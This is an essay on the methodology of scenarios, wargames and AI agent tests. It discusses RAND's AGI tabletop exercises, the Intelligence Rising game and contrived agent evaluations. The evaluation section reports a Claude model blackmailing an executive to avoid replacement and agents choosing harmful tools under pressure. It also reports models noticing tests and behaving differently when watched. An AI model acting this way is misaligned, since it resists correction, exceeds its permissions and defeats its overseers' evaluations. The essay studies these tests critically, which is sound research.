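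### Who decides what is plausible

To judge plausibility, organizers ask experts, look for precedents, set the story a few years ahead and see whether the players object, but they seldom calculate anything.

Expert review catches technical errors, such as an agent using a permission it doesn't have. It is less reliable for judging what could happen in an untested system. Slovic and colleagues describe seven internationally known engineers who predicted how high an embankment could get before the clay beneath it gave way. Each gave a range that should have had a 50% chance of containing the right answer, but none of the seven ranges did. If the engineers had judged their own uncertainty correctly and independently, that would happen about once in 128 attempts. A reviewer this overconfident will reject scenarios that should be included.

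Reviewers may also check something other than plausibility. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to help write 979 scenarios for testing AI agents, and software to check that an agent could complete each one. People also evaluated the generated material. The software check is useful for catching broken tests, but a scenario can pass it and still describe a situation no company will ever face.

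Precedent is harder to argue with, because a scenario based on a real deletion can't be impossible. However, the geographer Robert Kates, whom Slovic and colleagues quote, found that people living on flood plains were "prisoners of their experience" who tended to plan for nothing worse than the worst recent flood. AI agents have a much shorter history than rivers, so requiring a precedent for every scenario would exclude most of what a new model might do.

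A near-future setting leaves room for new events while keeping today's laws, companies and software mostly intact, but it also invites arguments about what will exist by then. In *Play to prevent*, Rautenbach (2025) calls for more wargames about AI and nuclear weapons, set in plausible futures, and complains that debate focuses too narrowly on implausible, fully autonomous systems. Rautenbach expects large nuclear states to keep the final decision in human hands, and would rather study how an AI system's advice changes that decision.

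This priority is sensible for nuclear command, but the two cases are more alike than "implausible" suggests. Rautenbach also cites largely unverified testimony that Israeli officers sometimes spent as little as 20 seconds checking a target that the Lavender AI system had recommended. A scenario in which a person approves every recommendation in 20 seconds may have much the same outcomes as one in which no one's approval is needed. An organizer who rejects full autonomy as implausible should at least keep the scenario with the tired officer.

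Players judge a scenario's plausibility last, when changing the premise is most inconvenient. Their objections are worth sorting. An engineer who says that the agent has no access to the archive is correcting a mistake. But if a manager says "our people would never let that happen," that may be the best reason to continue, because the exercise can test that assumption.

The sponsor, the planning team and, during play, the game's controllers have most of the power to reject a scenario. "Implausible" is a convenient reason because it sounds technical and needs little evidence, much like the controllers' first objection to nerve gas in Millennium Challenge. It would help if whoever rejected a scenario had to name the step that couldn't happen.

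### The argument over contrived tests

AI companies face the same problem when they test agents. In the best-known example, which Anthropic published in 2025, a Claude model worked as an email agent at an invented company. It could learn from the emails that the company was about to replace it and that the executive responsible was having an affair. In many runs, the model threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive called off the replacement. Models from other companies often did the same in later versions of the scenario. No real person was involved, and Anthropic said it knew of no such behavior in real use.

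Critics objected that the author had supplied the secret, the motive and the deadline, and had closed off less harmful ways for the model to achieve its goal. Anthropic acknowledged that it had limited the options on purpose. The model may also have simply been continuing a familiar plot, since its training data includes many stories in which a compromising email leads to blackmail. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute argued more generally in 2025 that work on scheming by AI models relied too heavily on striking anecdotes and too little on control conditions.

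The usual defense of far-fetched scenarios is that extreme cases reveal dispositions. Carmakers test cars in crashes that most drivers never experience, and people accept those tests as legitimate. Sehwag and colleagues make a similar argument in PropensityBench. Models with safety training rarely choose a harmful option in a calm setting, they say, just as most people avoid harmful acts until they are under severe stress or strong temptation. A test without pressure would therefore miss the models' harmful tendencies.

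In their test, an agent gets a task and two tools that can each complete it, one safe and one harmful. The instructions warn against the harmful tool, describe the damage it would do, and explain that both tools achieve the same result. The safe tool always returns an error, even when the agent uses it correctly. Meanwhile, messages put the agent under one of six kinds of pressure, such as a deadline or a shortage of resources. Combining the 979 scenarios with the six kinds of pressure gives 5,874 tasks.

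Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score for choosing harmful tools under pressure, at 79.0 percent, and OpenAI's o3 had the lowest. The critics' complaint applies here too, since the agent can finish the task only by doing harm. But the agent could leave the task unfinished, as an employer would want a person in the same position to do.

The comparisons within the test are more informative than the 79 percent. The neutral version serves as a control, and all the models chose harmful tools more often under pressure than without it. When the researchers gave the harmful tools innocent names but left their functions and the warnings unchanged, the score for OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8 to 59.3 percent. Both conditions were equally artificial, so the artificiality can't easily explain the difference. The model seems to have reacted more to alarming names than to the stated consequences.

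Even a perfect measurement of a disposition is only half of a risk estimate:

rate of harm = how often the situation arises × how often the agent does harm in it

If one task in 100,000 put an agent in such a situation, a 79 percent rate would mean about eight harmful acts per million tasks. If one task in 100 did, it would mean 7,900. The contrived test can estimate how often an agent acts harmfully in that situation, but not how often the situation arises. The blackmail scenario probably arises very rarely, although many less dramatic conflicts could involve the same disposition.

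Other researchers have tried to make the setting less strange. Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2026), in *Boiling the Frog*, cite reported incidents in which agents deleted company databases or a user's emails. They put agents in a simulated office with only three tools, for listing, reading and writing files. A user asks for harmless edits and later slips in a risky request, such as a change that weakens an approval rule. The agent fails only if a file ends up in a state the researchers defined beforehand as unsafe.

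Across nine models, these attacks succeeded 44.4 percent of the time, ranging from 20.5 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 92.9 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Neither is among the strongest models of late 2026. The agents behaved unsafely even though the scenarios involved no affair or looming shutdown. But in the office tests the agent goes along with a bad request, while in the blackmail scenario it comes up with the bad idea itself. An ordinary setting may give a model few occasions to do that, so a researcher who wants to study it will probably have to contrive one.

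### When the model knows it is a test

The most serious weakness in the argument that extreme cases reveal dispositions is that AI models, unlike cars in a crash test, can increasingly tell when they are being tested and may behave differently as a result.

In Anthropic's blackmail tests, Claude sometimes wrote in its reasoning that the situation was probably a test and sometimes that it was real. It resorted to blackmail much more often when it wrote that the situation was real. This is evidence against the theory that the model was only playing along with an obvious fiction. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the researchers did not assign the beliefs at random, and the beliefs a model writes down may not be what drives its behavior.

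Later models more often noticed that they were being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 often remarked that it seemed to be in a test when Anthropic tested it in September 2025. When researchers suppressed some of the internal activity associated with that recognition, the model behaved worse in some cases. In early 2026, the outside evaluator Apollo Research found that Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested so often that Apollo didn't think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. Awareness of evaluation was one of the six kinds of pressure in PropensityBench, all of which made harmful choices more common.

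A model that detects signs of a test may behave unusually well, or it may treat the scenario as unreal and do things it would otherwise avoid. The first possibility is worse for safety, because the good score can be mistaken for evidence of good character. Far-fetched tests are especially likely to be recognized, since their improbable coincidences are clues that the scenario is a test. Ordinary office tasks should give fewer clues, though they may still give some.

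Human players always know that they are in an exercise, and they may hold back too. The difference is that the organizer can ask them afterwards whether they would really have acted that way, and has some idea of how far to trust the answer.

### What a far-fetched scenario is good for

Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination, showing that an outcome is feasible, or setting bounds on a probability. But they called it highly misleading to use scenarios as the main way to assess probabilities.

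The strange version of the insurer's story can do the first two jobs. It might prompt the records manager to mention the court order, and a technical trial could confirm that the agent can delete the files. This version can also test a response that many crises would require, such as switching off the agent at night. A contrived test of a model can similarly show that a behavior is possible and what makes it more common, as the renamed tools did.

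The insurer can't use the same scenario to decide whether to spend its money on approvals or on email filters, because that depends on how often each failure happens. A good result doesn't mean much either, because a team that copes with a bizarre crisis may fail in an ordinary one, and a model that refuses to blackmail anyone may have recognized a famous test.

If the managers do need a rough probability, they should estimate it before they hear the story. The heart attack experiment suggests asking in whole numbers and starting with the broad event. They should first ask how many of 1,000 insurers with an agent like this one will, in the next year, lose files they were required to keep, and then how many of those losses would involve a court order, an overwritten backup and somebody on vacation.

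## How the opening scenario limits what players find

Estimating a probability before hearing the story keeps the story from influencing managers' estimates, but it doesn't help them find risks outside the story once play begins. The ideal test of how much an opening scenario limits players would keep the exercise's format the same and change only the crisis. RAND, a nonprofit American research organization, has come fairly close to this with a series of exercises on advanced AI. Its players have faced runaway AI agents, a race with China, an AI-generated virus and a disrupted economy. Each time, they mostly recommended preparing for the kind of crisis they had just faced.

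### Two hours on the day after

RAND calls these "Day After" exercises. Its researchers used the method to study nuclear proliferation before applying it to information warfare in 1995, according to RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*. They ran an invented conflict between Iran and the United States six times in five months, revising it as they went.

The AI version takes two hours and needs no preparation. Ten to 16 players usually act as the Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the American president on national security, and the facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. An expert briefs them on a crisis set 12 to 18 months ahead, in a world otherwise much like today's. They discuss options that their fictional staff have drafted and agree on advice for the president. In the second turn the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and they do it again. Some groups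 also work backward from the crisis to what could have prevented it.

The fullest account of the method comes from Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*. They expect American policy on AGI to develop mainly through crises, because AGI's effects are too uncertain for the government to deal with most of them in advance. So they want to learn from each exercise what the players needed to know, what capabilities they wished they had, and which playbooks (plans written beforehand for a type of emergency) somebody should write.

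That is a reasonable assumption about how governments behave. It also means the exercises will produce more ideas for responding to a disaster than for avoiding one.

RAND's Rich Girven describes the aim as "not prediction but preparedness". By October 2025, when RAND published its first report on the series, it had completed 52 runs of nine scenarios, totaling more than 1,400 hours of players' time. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of runs in the hundreds.

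### Twenty-six deaths in Los Angeles

Robot Insurgency is the scenario in the series that deals most directly with AI agents. RAND ran it four times over two months, starting in spring 2025.

In the first turn, somebody has attacked self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the systems that control water and power. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, there are disruptions across the country, and other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible. The government is considering military action against the suspected states and a shutdown of digital systems to contain AI agents, so the players probably didn't have to come up with AI agents as a suspect on their own. The scenario's name would have been another hint, if they saw it.

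A week later in the story, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through digital systems worldwide and taking over factories. They have no known motive and do not communicate.

The players spent much of the first turn discussing who was behind the attack, because the possible answers called for incompatible responses. If it was China, they would consider the attack an act of war and want to head off a Chinese move in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they would want a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue agent, they would need China's help quickly to lock down networks. The players also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centers that might be compromised.

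In all four runs, players wanted to switch off the most dangerous machines but doubted that the government could. They didn't know which infrastructure was most exposed, so they used the Department of Homeland Security's standard list of critical sectors instead. Once they knew about the agents, they wanted to fight back but weren't sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. They also wanted to know what goals a rogue agent might have and how to talk to it.

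Smith and colleagues turned these discussions into a list of seven main capabilities and five playbooks. The list includes fast analysis of AI models, backup systems for finance, food and health care, a back channel to Beijing, and rules of engagement for novel threats. Nothing on it concerns how the developer of the agents should have tested or contained them before release. AI companies appear as helpers who could lend the government their expertise. RAND asked players how to prevent future attacks, so they could have discussed developers. But when a scenario starts with 26 people dead and no known culprit, players have more urgent problems to discuss.

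### From a remark to a finding

A notetaker recorded what players said they needed and what their discussion implied they needed. RAND analysts who had watched the runs then picked out from the notes the issues that decisions seemed to depend on. This method can capture useful points that nobody stated outright, but it also gives the analysts a lot of discretion, because a "need" in the report could be anything from a formal request to an analyst's interpretation of a confused discussion.

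The notetakers were listening for issues, capabilities and playbooks. If a player had objected that RAND picked the wrong crisis, the objection would have been hard to fit under any of these headings. The evaluation guide similarly had no place for the insurer's records manager's remark about court orders.

Smith and colleagues do often give the number of runs in which a point came up, which is more than the organizers of the Valencia workshop did. They also break down the players in each run:

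| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current or former senior government leaders | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |

Two-thirds of the 50 players were analysts from RAND and other research organizations, so most of the advice to the imaginary president came from researchers. Of the 17 players with government experience, 11 were in the last run. One advantage of this mix is that any point raised in all four runs came up both in a room full of officials and in a room of mostly junior analysts. For points raised in only one or two runs, Smith and colleagues don't say which runs, so readers can't tell who raised them.

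RAND first recruited officials from offices that handle AI policy, then added other agencies with national security duties, people recommended by invitees or RAND's own AI experts, and policymakers who had shown an interest in AI. Players with government experience came from the military, the intelligence agencies, and departments such as State, Treasury and Commerce, while the outside analysts came from universities and think tanks. RAND does not mention inviting anyone from a water company or a city government, although such people would have to keep water flowing in Los Angeles and might have known whether a water plant can still be run by hand.

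### Who chose loss of control

Like the organizers of the Ottawa workshop, Smith and colleagues explain why they picked their crisis. They chose to "lean into the risk of the loss of control" because people often describe that risk as potentially very large, though they acknowledge that nobody knows what form it would take.

RAND put loss of control into the exercise before play began, so its prominence in the report is not evidence that 50 players consider it the main danger. Summarizing the report as "RAND exercises identify loss of control as a top risk" would present RAND's own choice as a result.

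RAND funded the work from its operating income and from gifts. Smith and colleagues name eight donors that made or recommended gifts: Open Philanthropy, Jaan Tallinn, Good Ventures, Founders Pledge, Longview, Ergo Impact, DALHAP Investments and Charlottes och Fredriks Stiftelse. Several, including Tallinn and Open Philanthropy, have funded other work on catastrophic risks from AI for years. RAND states that its donors and grantors "have no influence over research findings or recommendations", and repeats this on the page for its Center for the Geopolitics of AGI, which runs the series.

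The statement covers the end of the process but doesn't mention the choice of scenario. In Millennium Challenge, influence over the choice of question was the hardest kind to detect. There is no sign that a donor asked for a scenario about rogue agents. The series also includes games about economic disruption, which RAND started running in April 2025, around the same time as Robot Insurgency, and a donor who cared only about runaway AI would have had little reason to want them. It is more likely that donors who worry about AGI support a center that already shares the worry, and its staff then write scenarios about AGI without anyone telling them to.

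### Changing the crisis

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario in which the danger is falling behind. Players first learn that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company says it has passed a threshold that amounts to AGI and asks for direct government support.

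Players wanted to know whether either claim was true and how much being first would matter. They often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation, and some saw a case for giving AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data. Players who thought AGI would give its first owner an advantage favored more aggressive action, which would bypass the government's usual procedures.

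*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 senior officials, analysts and specialists. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several governments and other groups race to get similar weapons. The players debated whether AI had transformed the biological threat or merely added to it, and whether to restrict AI models or go after the people who might misuse them. Among capabilities, they ranked better biological surveillance and early warning highest.

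The largest set of games dealt with the economy. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Shenk, Girven and colleagues, 2026) draws on 26 runs of two scenarios, Economic Crisis and Business and Civil Society, held between April 2025 and May 2026. The players came from government, business and civil society. In the second scenario they also played leaders from business and civil society, according to the summary in Society Speaks' *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Business and Civil Society Scenario* (2026). In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could put whole categories of workers out of a job far faster than existing safety nets could handle.

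RAND Europe developed the European exercises with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and Mila, a research institute in Quebec. They ran one session each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior officials acting as a cabinet. In the scenario, criminals are using FlowGPT, a fictional state-backed AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, a competitor releases an equally capable model with few safeguards and open weights, so anybody can download and run it. Any influence the government had over FlowGPT's developer is then of little use.

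| Scenario | What goes wrong | Players | Runs | Main needs identified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robot Insurgency | Uncontrolled AI agents attack infrastructure | 50 officials and analysts | 4 | Fast attribution and AI analysis, resilient infrastructure, a response plan |
| Two Moonshots | China and an American company race to AGI | People acting as presidential advisers | 6 | Ways to check technical claims, a framework for dealing with AI companies |
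| Viral Uplift | An AI-generated virus causes a pandemic | 119 officials, analysts and specialists | 10 | Biological surveillance, tracking who has the technology, intelligence |
| Economic Crisis; Business and Civil Society | Advanced AI disrupts the economy | People from government, business and civil society | 26 | Protection for displaced workers |
| European exercises | Criminals exploit a state-backed model, then an open-weight rival appears | 15–20 senior officials per country | 3 | Agreed crisis thresholds, independent testing of AI, cyberdefense reviews |

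The table omits some of RAND's scenarios, such as one called Cyber Surprise that Girven mentions. It covers 49 runs in total, out of the hundreds that RAND has held.

### Does the premise simply come back out?

The last column follows the second one closely. Players who face a virus ask for ways to detect viruses, and players who face mass unemployment worry about safety nets. This doesn't necessarily mean that players find only what the authors put in.

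RAND asked players what they would need in the pandemic they were facing, so the exercise would have failed if it had produced no advice about pandemics. But the players ranked only what they would want after a virus had escaped, so "highest-priority capability" should not be read as a ranking of everything a government should do about AI.

The ranking in Viral Uplift is still informative. The players could have ranked restrictions on AI models first, since AI had generated the virus, but they preferred a measure that would work just as well against a virus from a bat. Perhaps they thought restricting models was impractical, or perhaps it was too late for that to help because the virus was already out. Starting a few runs a month before the accident would help separate these explanations.

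The comparison in the table is also far from an experiment, because the players and dates differed between scenarios, and in Europe the countries and organizers did too. Specialists invited to a game about viruses may have favored biological surveillance before they arrived. In a proper test, the organizers would randomly assign players from a single pool to two scenarios in the same month, and ask everyone before and after what their government should do first about AI. If only the virus players' answers shifted toward biological measures, the scenario's premise would be the likely cause.

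### The same players with one new fact

Robot Insurgency contains a smaller comparison, between two turns played by the same people. In the first turn, players considered military moves against China. In the second, less than two hours later in real time, players in all four runs said that international cooperation, including with China, was vital.

The players had already said in the first turn that a rogue agent would call for cooperation with China, so the new information didn't change their minds. From the briefing in the second turn, they learned which of their own plans to use. This seems to be a large part of how a premise affects the results. People come with conditional opinions, the author decides which condition holds, and the report then presents the matching opinion as the advice.

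Different opening scenarios help explain why two RAND reports, published eight days apart in October 2025, seem to contradict each other. The scenario in Two Moonshots makes China the rival, and the players disagreed about how to respond. Those more afraid of falling behind wanted to slow China's progress or speed up America's, while those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing. In Robot Insurgency, the wish to cooperate came up in every run. An official who read only Two Moonshots would think experts were divided over whether to cooperate with China on AI, while one who read only Robot Insurgency would conclude that experts generally want a back channel. To interpret either finding, the official would need to know what had gone wrong in the scenario.

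The European exercises show that a small detail in the opening scenario can also limit what players find. RAND and its partners made the state a backer of FlowGPT's developer, and how to deal with a national champion became one of the main issues. In Robot Insurgency, nobody knew who had built the agents, so the players had no company they might hesitate to punish. The difference comes from a line or two in each script and probably has little to do with how Europeans and Americans think about technology companies.

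### Risks that never come up

A risk can be missing from a report even if the players took it seriously. Job loss, for example, was the leading finding of the economic games but does not appear among the needs from Robot Insurgency, although RAND was running both in spring 2025. The Robot Insurgency players did ask about economic harm, but they meant harm from their own emergency measures. They may have been very worried about jobs, but they would have had no reason to mention it in a two-hour meeting about robot attacks.

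Changing the premise can also fill a gap about companies' responsibilities. In *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) start from the premise that governments alone probably can't manage the risks of transformative AI in time, and ask what everyone else could do. They suggest that leading developers set up dedicated AI risk teams and write safety cases, documented arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Large buyers, investors and insurers could reward developers for careful work. Employers and unions could plan for retraining. A smaller company that only uses AI could put a named executive in charge, keep a list of its AI systems, and make sure a person can override them when the stakes are high.

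That last suggestion would help the insurer with the missing court files more than anything the Robot Insurgency players asked for. Cibralic and colleagues drew on interviews and earlier research as well as five RAND tabletop exercises, so their conclusions don't come from the games alone. Their conclusions also follow from their starting point, because researchers who look for things businesses can do will find some.

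### What a fourth run adds

Repeating a scenario is still worthwhile. Players wanted to shut down dangerous machines in all four runs of Robot Insurgency, but they discussed the public's reaction in only two. In those two, they disagreed about whether civilians should destroy suspicious robots themselves. Some thought the threat was big enough to justify it, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed.

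Players in only one of RAND's four runs pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised the phone and data networks that everyone planned to use to coordinate the response. This is an important objection to nearly every plan on the list. If RAND had held only one of the four runs, it would have had a one-in-four chance of hearing this objection.

Between the four runs, RAND made small changes to the scenario and the options to sharpen the discussion, much as its researchers had revised the Iran scenario in 1995. Such changes make for better exercises, but they also make agreement among the later runs a little less impressive, because the organizers had adjusted the material based on what earlier groups discussed.

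Repeating an exercise shows how responses to the same facts vary. In every run of Robot Insurgency, players learned from the second briefing that uncontrolled agents were responsible for the attack. No group had to deal with a government that wrongly blamed rogue agents, or with a state that had ordered the attack and passed it off as an accident. Some players asked for ways to tell an accident from an intentional attack, which suggests that they saw the problem, but they got the answer in the next briefing. A hundred more runs would teach RAND a lot about how officials respond to uncontrolled agents, but RAND still wouldn't have seen anyone act on a false attribution.

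Girven describes nine scenarios, which is more variety than most organizers of AI exercises can offer. For coverage, that number is more relevant than the 1,400 hours of discussion, although that total is impressive and Girven is right that each run "adds data".

In future runs, Smith and colleagues may give players the fast attribution they asked for, or a country with better-protected infrastructure, and see whether it helps. They may also give players a finished playbook to criticize. This plan is better than simply repeating the exercise because it can test the 2025 players' belief that knowing the culprit would let them choose the right response. If a group that learns the culprit on the first day does no better, that would weaken the case for the 2025 report's top recommendation.

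### What turns up under several premises

A need for biological surveillance depends on the scenario including a virus. If the same need appears in scenarios about a cyberattack, a race with China and a crime wave, none of those crises alone can fully explain it, which is the main reason to give recurring findings more weight.

The clearest case is the government's ability to examine AI systems for itself. Players in Two Moonshots needed to check an American company's claim to have built AGI. Players in Robot Insurgency wanted to be able to analyze an unfamiliar AI model quickly. The European officials had no trustworthy way to measure FlowGPT's risks and had to rely on what its developer chose to tell them.

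A closely related need is a working relationship between governments and AI companies before a crisis. Players in Two Moonshots wanted a framework for it, and those in Robot Insurgency thought the government might have to borrow the companies' experts. The Europeans wanted regular information from developers and suggested using public funding and government purchases as leverage to get it.

The need to prepare in advance also comes up repeatedly. Officials in Europe spent time arguing about whether they were in a national crisis, and concluded that governments should agree on thresholds beforehand. The Robot Insurgency players wanted a detailed response plan. This finding deserves less weight, though, because RAND sets out to learn which playbooks are missing, so players were likely to name some.

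The demand for technical expertise has a milder version of the same problem. In all three scenarios, the authors withheld a technical fact, such as who was behind the attack, whether the AGI claim was true or how dangerous the model was. Officials who lack such a fact will naturally want someone who can find it. Gregory Smith also co-wrote all four American reports in the table, so their premises are not independent. In Europe, one partner was an institute that tests AI models for a government, and it would have welcomed the conclusion that governments need independent testing. But the same need came up in the American exercises, where the institute is not listed as a partner.

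This is probably the best-supported finding in the series, partly because people can check it without another game. Whether a government can test an AI model without its developer's help depends on its staff, computers and legal powers. That makes the finding similar to what Rubel calls unconditional knowledge, like the state agency's discovery that it had to request federal help formally. The same goes for the European officials' complaint that their agencies had no baseline assessment of how exposed critical infrastructure was to AI-enabled attacks, which a minister could check the next morning.

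Findings from other authors would help more than further RAND scenarios. The need for international cooperation, which came up in both Robot Insurgency and the European exercises, has a little support of this kind. International agreements and doubts about their robustness are also recurring themes in Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about AI development that Gruetzemacher (2024) describes.

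RAND plans to combine the results from its scenarios and look for trends. Counting the scenarios in which a finding appears would be better than counting the runs. More than half of the 49 runs in the table were economic, so a count of runs could put job loss first only because RAND held games about the economy most often.

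## How rules, roles and referees steer the outcome

In RAND's "Day After" games, the next briefing arrives whatever the players recommend. When players' decisions have consequences, somebody has to work them out, and the author's influence then lasts until the final turn. Suppose the fraudster in the insurer's wargame hides an instruction in an email, and under the rules this works on a die roll of three or higher. The designer has already given the trick a two-in-three chance of working. A facilitator who decides outcomes by judgment has the same power, but nobody can look up the odds afterwards.

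Intelligence Rising, a game about a race to build advanced AI, is unusually well documented. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 games, totalling almost 200 hours of play, that three facilitators ran between September 2020 and July 2024. The game is meant to explore possible futures and to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI.

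### How Intelligence Rising works

The basic game has four teams: the governments of the United States and China, and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each team has a budget and scores for soft power (influence), hard power (military strength) and cyber power. A turn covers two years. In each turn, every team does the following:

1. It negotiates with the other teams.
2. It chooses two "policy actions", which can be anything the players think of, such as passing a law, bribing a rival's researchers or blockading Taiwan.
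3. It divides its research effort among projects on a technology tree, a chart of which advances lead to which.

Teams commit to their moves without knowing what the other teams have chosen, and can keep some moves secret. The facilitator then works out what happens.

The tree has four levels. The top level is "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. On the way up, new AI products bring "concerns", which are harms that the designers wrote in advance and that players can spend actions to reduce.

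Dice rolls help determine whether cyberattacks succeed, who wins American elections, and whether a team's transformative AI is safe. If several teams deploy transformative AI, each rolls separately, and one unsafe system is enough to make the story end badly.

That rule makes a good ending less likely as more teams deploy. If each system had an 80 percent chance of being safe, one team deploying alone would give the world an 80 percent chance of a good ending. With three teams, the chance would be 0.8³, or about 51 percent. So when the facilitators conclude that races are dangerous, their conclusion comes partly from the multiplication built into their rules. The rule is reasonable if one unsafe system could ruin the world, but the game provides no evidence for that because the rule assumes it.

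### The referee's share

Exercises differ in how they settle the results of players' moves. In some, players only discuss their decisions, so there are no results to settle. In a matrix game, the referee uses a table to weigh the resources behind each move. Large wargames often have a separate control team, like the one that refloated the blue fleet in Millennium Challenge. Intelligence Rising combines dice with a facilitator's judgment on the spot, and its three facilitators sometimes ruled differently on the same kind of move.

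Nationalization, where a government takes over an AI company, is a good example. When the American team tried it, facilitators required extra checks to represent opposition in Congress or a legal challenge from the company, but they treated it as acceptable in China. Gruetzemacher and colleagues then found that nationalization gave the best chance of winning, especially alongside international agreements, and that it was easier in China, which often helped China.

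The extra checks are defensible, since a large American company probably would sue. But when facilitators make a path harder for one country, the other is likely to do better on it.

The players also shaped the outcome. Those playing the Chinese government and its company usually sat together and planned as one team, although the facilitators presented them as separate. They also tended to put effort into safety. Partly because of games like these, the facilitators became more accepting of China winning an AI race, at least if Western countries kept their autonomy.

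Most of the players came from the United States and Europe, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues doubt that confident portrayals are necessarily accurate. In the Ottawa workshop, participants could not think of any benefits from a superintelligence controlled by China. Western players have imagined China both as the responsible power and as the worst possible owner of advanced AI, so neither portrayal is good evidence about Beijing.

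Gruetzemacher and colleagues deserve credit for publishing a table that pairs recurring results with the relevant rules. The following selection separates what the designers and facilitators supplied from what the players did:

| What tended to happen | What the rules or rulings supplied | What the players did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Governments reacted too late | Companies race ahead unless governments act early | Chose unimaginative policies, often about existing problems |
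| Elections disrupted American strategy | An American election every two turns, settled by dice | Decided how a new president would behave |
| Nationalization worked better in China | Extra checks for the American government | Cooperated closely on the Chinese side |
| Agreements to slow down or share AI fell apart | A secret question to each party about whether it would comply | Usually at least one team cheated |
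| Stolen research changed the endgame | Cyber power scores, secret moves and dice | Chose to attack, and often neglected security |
| Global stability fell from 7 out of 10 to 2 or 3 by turn four | Concerns lower stability if nobody deals with them | Left concerns alone and made hostile moves |

The rules probably account for most of the finding about slow governments. The designers say they built the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. The limit on actions puts governments further behind. A government that wants to regulate AI has to use one of its two actions, though a real government can do hundreds of things in two years. Research, by contrast, has its own allocation and continues every turn.

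Whether agreements were broken depended more on the players. Cheating was easier when the teams had put little effort into verification, but a team could always answer that it would comply. Still, a facilitator who asks a team in private whether it wants to cheat may be suggesting the idea.

The only way to tell exactly how much the rules shaped a result is to change a rule and play again. The facilitators may already have the games they need for one such comparison. In 2023 they introduced a "policy tree", based on recent research into governing advanced AI, but they left the games that used it out of the study. If governments did noticeably better in those games, the shortage of ideas in the earlier ones was partly due to a lack of ready-made options.

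### Why no team waited

No team delayed deploying transformative AI because of imminent safety concerns, even though facilitators explicitly offered that choice in almost all the games. Many players knew about AI safety, and teams playing companies spent a lot of time telling governments how important it was.

Written records cover less than half of the 43 games. Facilitators filled in a form for 17, wrote a client report for about a quarter, and otherwise relied on memory. But they would probably remember a team that had finished its AI and then declined to use it, so the finding that no team did this is more trustworthy than the many findings about what "often" happened.

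Players never held back a finished system, but they sometimes paused earlier, before anyone had reached the top of the tree, and those games often avoided catastrophe.

The rules discourage waiting to deploy. Suppose two companies each have a system with a 60 percent chance of being safe. If both deploy, the chance of a good ending is 36 percent (0.6 × 0.6). If one waits, the chance is 60 percent, but the company that waited has lost the race. Teams often reached transformative AI on the final turn, so they could not wait for a later one. The players also had little to lose, since a catastrophe in the game would not harm them.

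But real companies also have rivals and something to win, so a game without these would be unrealistic too. In at least ten games, more than half of the participants worked in AI development or governance, so one might expect them to be the most likely to wait.

People who worry about reckless AI companies may play them as reckless. The result is decent evidence that players with a company's goals and a rival close behind won't stop on their own, but much weaker evidence about a real company's board, which would have to live with the consequences and could wait for more than one turn. Adding a few turns after deployment, or counting a safe second place as a win, would show whether the finding depends on how the game ends.

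### From privacy to catastrophe

In the first couple of turns, players tended to worry about privacy, disinformation and biased algorithms, especially in games held before the release of ChatGPT. In later turns, they usually worried more about catastrophe. Gruetzemacher and colleagues see this shift as a sign that the game is useful for broadening players' view of the risks.

A simpler explanation is the technology tree. Every turn moves the players closer to AI that could transform the world, and the designers decided in advance which harms come with which products. By the last turn, two governments are close to war over an AI system, and a player who brings up data protection will seem to have missed the point, even though nobody has solved the privacy problem or shown that it was small.

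Some players did keep working on the earlier problems. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe government players still focused on misinformation and data governance while companies pursued transformative AI, and give this as an example of policy that reacts too late. They may be right, but a designer who expected AI to erode privacy steadily for ten years could have built a tree in which those players were the only ones focused on the right problem.

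As with RAND's games, it would help to ask players about their priorities before and after play. The facilitators acknowledge that their account of players' beliefs is based on impressions formed during and just after the games, and say a separate study with surveys and interviews is under way.

### What the designers concede

In the study by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, the three facilitators helped design the game, ran it, supplied the reflections that served as data, and co-wrote the paper. They acknowledge that they pushed stories in particular directions, "both explicitly and implicitly". They are also similar in age, gender and academic affiliation.

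A fourth author, Alexander Saeri, who had not facilitated any games, led the session that collected the three facilitators' views. Each facilitator first wrote down answers alone, and then all three worked together to group them. This is better than one person writing up everybody's memories, but the facilitators had exchanged lessons for years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three strangers.

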